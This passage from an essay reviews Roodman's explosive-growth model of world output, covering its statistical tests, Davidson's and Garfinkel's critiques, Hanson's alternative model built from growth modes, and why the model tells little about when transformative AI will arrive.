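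Roodman stopped his series in 2000 to compare it with DeLong's. DeLong's figures give weaker feedback but an earlier explosion date, 2022, which has passed without an explosion. Roodman's shortened series puts the median explosion date at 2031, 31 years after its last observation. Adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 extends the series by 19 years and moves the median to 2047, 28 years after the new last observation.

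## How the model compares with the historical record

Roodman's explosion date moved later when he added the data for 2010 and 2019, because the world economy had grown more slowly than the equation predicted. One such miss could be chance, so he ran several tests to see whether the misses across the whole record look random.

### Roodman's tests

The most lenient test compares actual output with 10,000 simulated histories that start from the output of 10,000 BCE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Roodman fitted the parameters to the same series and the simulations vary so widely that even the middle fifth explode at dates spread over more than a thousand years.

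A stricter test takes one observation at a time. Given output at one date, the model implies a range of values for the next date, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that range. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each should be independent of the one before. The preferred fit passes on evenness, since percentiles at least this uneven would occur 49% of the time if the model were right, though Roodman warns that 35 observations may be too few to reveal a failure. It fails on independence, since a correlation at least this strong between successive percentiles would occur only 0.7% of the time. The fits with annual data after 1950 fail on both.

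The correlation comes largely from the last two centuries. Roodman refitted the model for each date using only earlier observations, as a forecaster at the time would have had to. Actual output in 1820 falls at about the 95th percentile of the forecast based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 also ranks high, while output since 1960 ranks low. Davidson reports that 1980 lies between the 40th and 50th percentiles, and 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 between the 20th and 30th.

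None of these recent figures is unusual alone, but together they are. In the equation, a bad decade lowers later growth only by leaving output lower, and the next decade's shock is independent. Four independent observations would all fall below the 30th percentile less than 1% of the time. This somewhat overstates how unusual the run is, because the four were chosen after the fact. Still, the runs suggest that lasting influences missing from the equation raised growth during the industrial revolution and have lowered it in recent decades. Falling fertility is an obvious candidate for the recent influence. If that influence persists, a forecast from 2019 will probably overestimate growth too.

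Growth sped up again after earlier slowdowns, so Davidson compared the recent one with them. Output rose only 1.7-fold during the slow growth from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, and it did not rise at all between 1200 and 1400. From 1970 to 2020 it rose 5.4-fold. The recent slowdown is therefore short in years but long when measured by growth in output, which drives acceleration in Roodman's equation. Davidson takes this as weak evidence that the slowdown has a systematic cause.

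The slowdown has lasted longer in the richest economies, where growth has been roughly exponential since about 1900 while output has risen 10- to 15-fold. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the predicted median. Catch-up growth in poorer countries has hidden part of this slowdown in the world total.

### The 7% growth forecast

Davidson examined why the equation's median growth forecast for 2020 was as high as 7%. Part of the reason is that the level of output determines the forecast, and output had never been higher. The equation also treats the slow growth of recent decades as bad luck with no bearing on the future, so it forecasts an immediate return to the growth rate that matches the level of output.

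Starting from 7% growth brings explosive growth much closer. In the fitted equation, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold. The rate must double 1.8 times to go from 2%, the recent rate in the richest economies, to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. A forecast that starts at 7% therefore skips half the doublings between 2% and 24%. These are also the slower half, since output takes longest to rise 3.5-fold when growth is slow.

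Davidson adjusted the model to start from slower growth. With growth in 2020 set to 3.5%, about the world average over the previous twenty years, the median first year of explosive growth moves from 2043 to about 2075. With growth set to 2%, it moves to about 2110 or later, depending on the method. One method multiplies the model's growth rate by two-sevenths at every instant.

For the other method, Davidson built a separate model. He divided history into periods in which GWP grew by 60% and calculated how much the average growth rate changed from each period to the next. The model starts from the current growth rate and applies these changes in random draws. Growth still tends to accelerate, because in the past the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. In the main version, the median year of explosive growth is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. Giving older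 periods less weight delays the median by about a decade and leaves a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens.

Davidson acknowledges that these adjustments may go too far. If growth has been unusually slow in recent decades, it may partly return to the long-run trend, but his model carries all of the slowness forward. He thinks a model between the two extremes would be more realistic, though he did not build one.

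### Growth since 2019

The years since 2019 provide a small test of the model, because it was not fitted to data from that period. On the central path of the preferred fit, GWP grows by an average of 7.5% a year from 2019 and is about 66% higher by 2026. At the 2019 growth rate of 2.9%, it would be 22% higher. Actual growth, including the 2020 pandemic recession and the rebound, has been far closer to 2.9%.

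A rise of 22% lies at about the 15th percentile of the model's distribution for 2026, the middle 80% of which runs from about 13% to about 165%. That is low, but not low enough to refute the model. The test is easy to pass, however, because the fitted shocks are much larger than the fluctuations of recent decades and so make the range wide. With the same central path and shocks half as large, a 22% rise would be near the 2nd percentile. The fit to annual data has smaller shocks, but its central path is also slower, with a rise of 38% by 2026, so 22% is near the 18th percentile.

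Another low observation would also lengthen the run of low observations that is already evidence against the model. Restarting the preferred equation in 2026 with the same parameters, and with output 22% higher than in 2019, gives a median explosion date of about 2051. The explosion would then be about 25 years away, only three years less than in 2019.

### Doubts about the early data

All these tests take the early figures as given. The researcher Ben Garfinkel examined those figures in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He wrote most of it before Roodman's paper came out, so he mainly addresses Kremer's version of the theory, in which the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy. He found very little evidence that growth had followed such a trend before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400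 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Even taken at face value, the population data up to 1700 do not clearly show acceleration. Garfinkel's estimate of the feedback exponent from these data has a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.5. This interval includes zero, the value for exponential growth, but its upper end is close to the 0.558 that Roodman estimates for population with later data included. The early data therefore cannot rule out either steady exponential growth or fairly strong feedback.

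Whether growth accelerated before 1500 depends heavily on the output figure for 1 CE. In Roodman's series, output grows by about 0.04% a year over the ten thousand years before that date and by about 0.08% a year from then until 1500. If output in 1 CE was really 75% higher, which is the limit of the uncertainty Roodman assigns to it, growth was about 0.045% a year before 1 CE and 0.046% after, and the acceleration disappears.

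The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar calculation in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He provisionally accepted that errors in the figure for 1 CE could be large enough to remove any evidence about growth rates in this period. He thinks this mostly leaves people with the beliefs they held before looking at the data. He still favors continuous acceleration because it is the simpler hypothesis and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better.

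The forecast depends less on the ancient figures than the historical claim does. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to series with later and later starting dates. Every refit led to explosive growth eventually, but it was more likely than not by 2100 only when the data began in 1300 or earlier, and not when they began in 1600 or 1800. A forecaster can therefore discard most of the ancient record and still get an early date by extrapolating. The ancient record still matters for whether extrapolating is reasonable, because if growth was roughly steady until 1500 and sped up only once, that acceleration may already be over.

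### One acceleration or several episodes

Garfinkel thinks a one-time transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Farming economies ran on muscle, wood and wind, and organized research contributed almost nothing to their growth. He finds it plausible that industrial economies can grow faster for reasons unrelated to their size. Christiano objected that if many separate changes raised growth, they should have raised it gradually, unless something made them happen together. Garfinkel answered that one change can set off others, citing the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which expanding trade raised wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labor-saving machines.

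Farming may have produced earlier episodes of the same kind. Garfinkel collected studies that use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains to estimate past populations. In several regions, population surged within a particular millennium, and the studies tend to link the surge to the start of intensive farming. Christiano replied that the supposed turning points differ from one series to another, and that a continuous process with random shocks also produces spurts. Garfinkel himself thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data cannot help decide between the two views. Roodman still liked this part of the work best because it suggests that the agricultural revolution brought distinct accelerations in different places.

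The main mathematical alternative to Roodman's equation also divides history into episodes. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson added together several exponential curves, each growing at a constant rate from the beginning. A fast-growing curve starts out too small to notice, but it eventually overtakes the others and then sets the growth rate of the whole economy.

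A plain sum of the curves makes each transition fairly sudden. In a second version, Hanson combined two curves x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a high value of a gives an abrupt switch and a value near zero gives a very gradual one. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He interprets this to mean that farming replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other grow.

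| Growth mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Becomes largest | Doubling time, second version | Becomes largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | not needed | not needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's plain sum has an average error of 1.8% by his measure, compared with 10% for the best curve of von Foerster's type, which reached infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's versions has eight parameters, twice as many as Roodman's equation, and extra parameters nearly always improve a fit. Hanson added the 58-year mode mainly because the plain sum could not reproduce a slow industrial transition without it.

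Recent growth doesn't fit Hanson's model well either. In the second version, which he prefers, growth should still be rising toward nearly 12% a year, a doubling time of 6.3 years. The doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

### Roodman's replies

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. A growth rate proportional to output means a B of exactly 1, but any B above zero is enough for an explosion, so rejecting a B of 1 is little evidence against a B of 0.55. This objection is a fair answer to much of the case against Kremer. It does not address Garfinkel's estimate from data up to 1700, whose interval includes zero, or the problem with the figure for 1 CE.

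His second objection is that the rival accounts can't be compared by how well they fit unless each has a stated theory of its errors, because anyone can draw a curve through the data and call the gaps error. A proper model specifies how the errors arise, usually with each independent of the last, so that a run of errors in the same direction can show the model is wrong. Garfinkel and Hanson did not specify this, but Roodman did, and his own model fails by that standard because its errors are correlated. This does not show that Hanson's curves are better, because no one has tested them the same way.

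Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he sees a significant chance that they are all over. He wanted to know whether the apparent episodes could be random variation around a smooth acceleration, and within his model they could not.

Roodman adds that the future would be no safer to predict if growth came in episodes. If the next transition resembles earlier ones, the second version of Hanson's model gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Its estimated start dates, 1976 and 1996, had passed by the time Hanson published them, though the plain sum also allows 2032 and 2066. Roodman points out that a further transition could follow within days and bring a doubling time of seconds, which again leads toward infinity. Two past transitions are a very small sample for predicting the speed of a third, but they make it hard to rule one out, as Davidson also argues.

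Roodman's remaining argument for giving his model some weight rests on its extreme outcomes. Because the model allows infinite output, its average forecast is infinite, and so is the average of any conventional forecast that gives the model even a tiny weight. This proves little, because the infinity comes from the part of the equation that cannot be true. But a weaker version of the argument holds. A forecaster who gives the model a 10% weight, and otherwise rules out explosive growth, should put the chance of it by 2043 at about 5%, which is small but far more than a conventional forecast allows.

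### Using the model to date transformative AI

Some people have hoped to use the model to predict when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that raises world economic growth to 20–30% a year or more. They argue that long-run history points to explosive growth within decades, and that such AI must be coming soon because only AI could plausibly cause that growth.

Davidson rejects this argument. It would have misled anyone who relied on it over the past few decades, because the predicted date kept moving later. The model's 7% starting point also makes its dates too early. His most basic objection is that, with the population link broken, the model cannot predict when people will build advanced AI. It could describe the growth that followed if such AI restored the link.

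Even after that, the speed of growth could be very different from the historical pattern. People can copy AI systems, and the cost of running one may be unrelated to the cost of raising and feeding a person. AI may also find it easier or harder than people do to keep making discoveries. The twelve thousand years of output figures don't measure any of these things. Davidson concludes that the model is useful mainly as a sign that growth could accelerate dramatically, and should have little influence on AI timelines.
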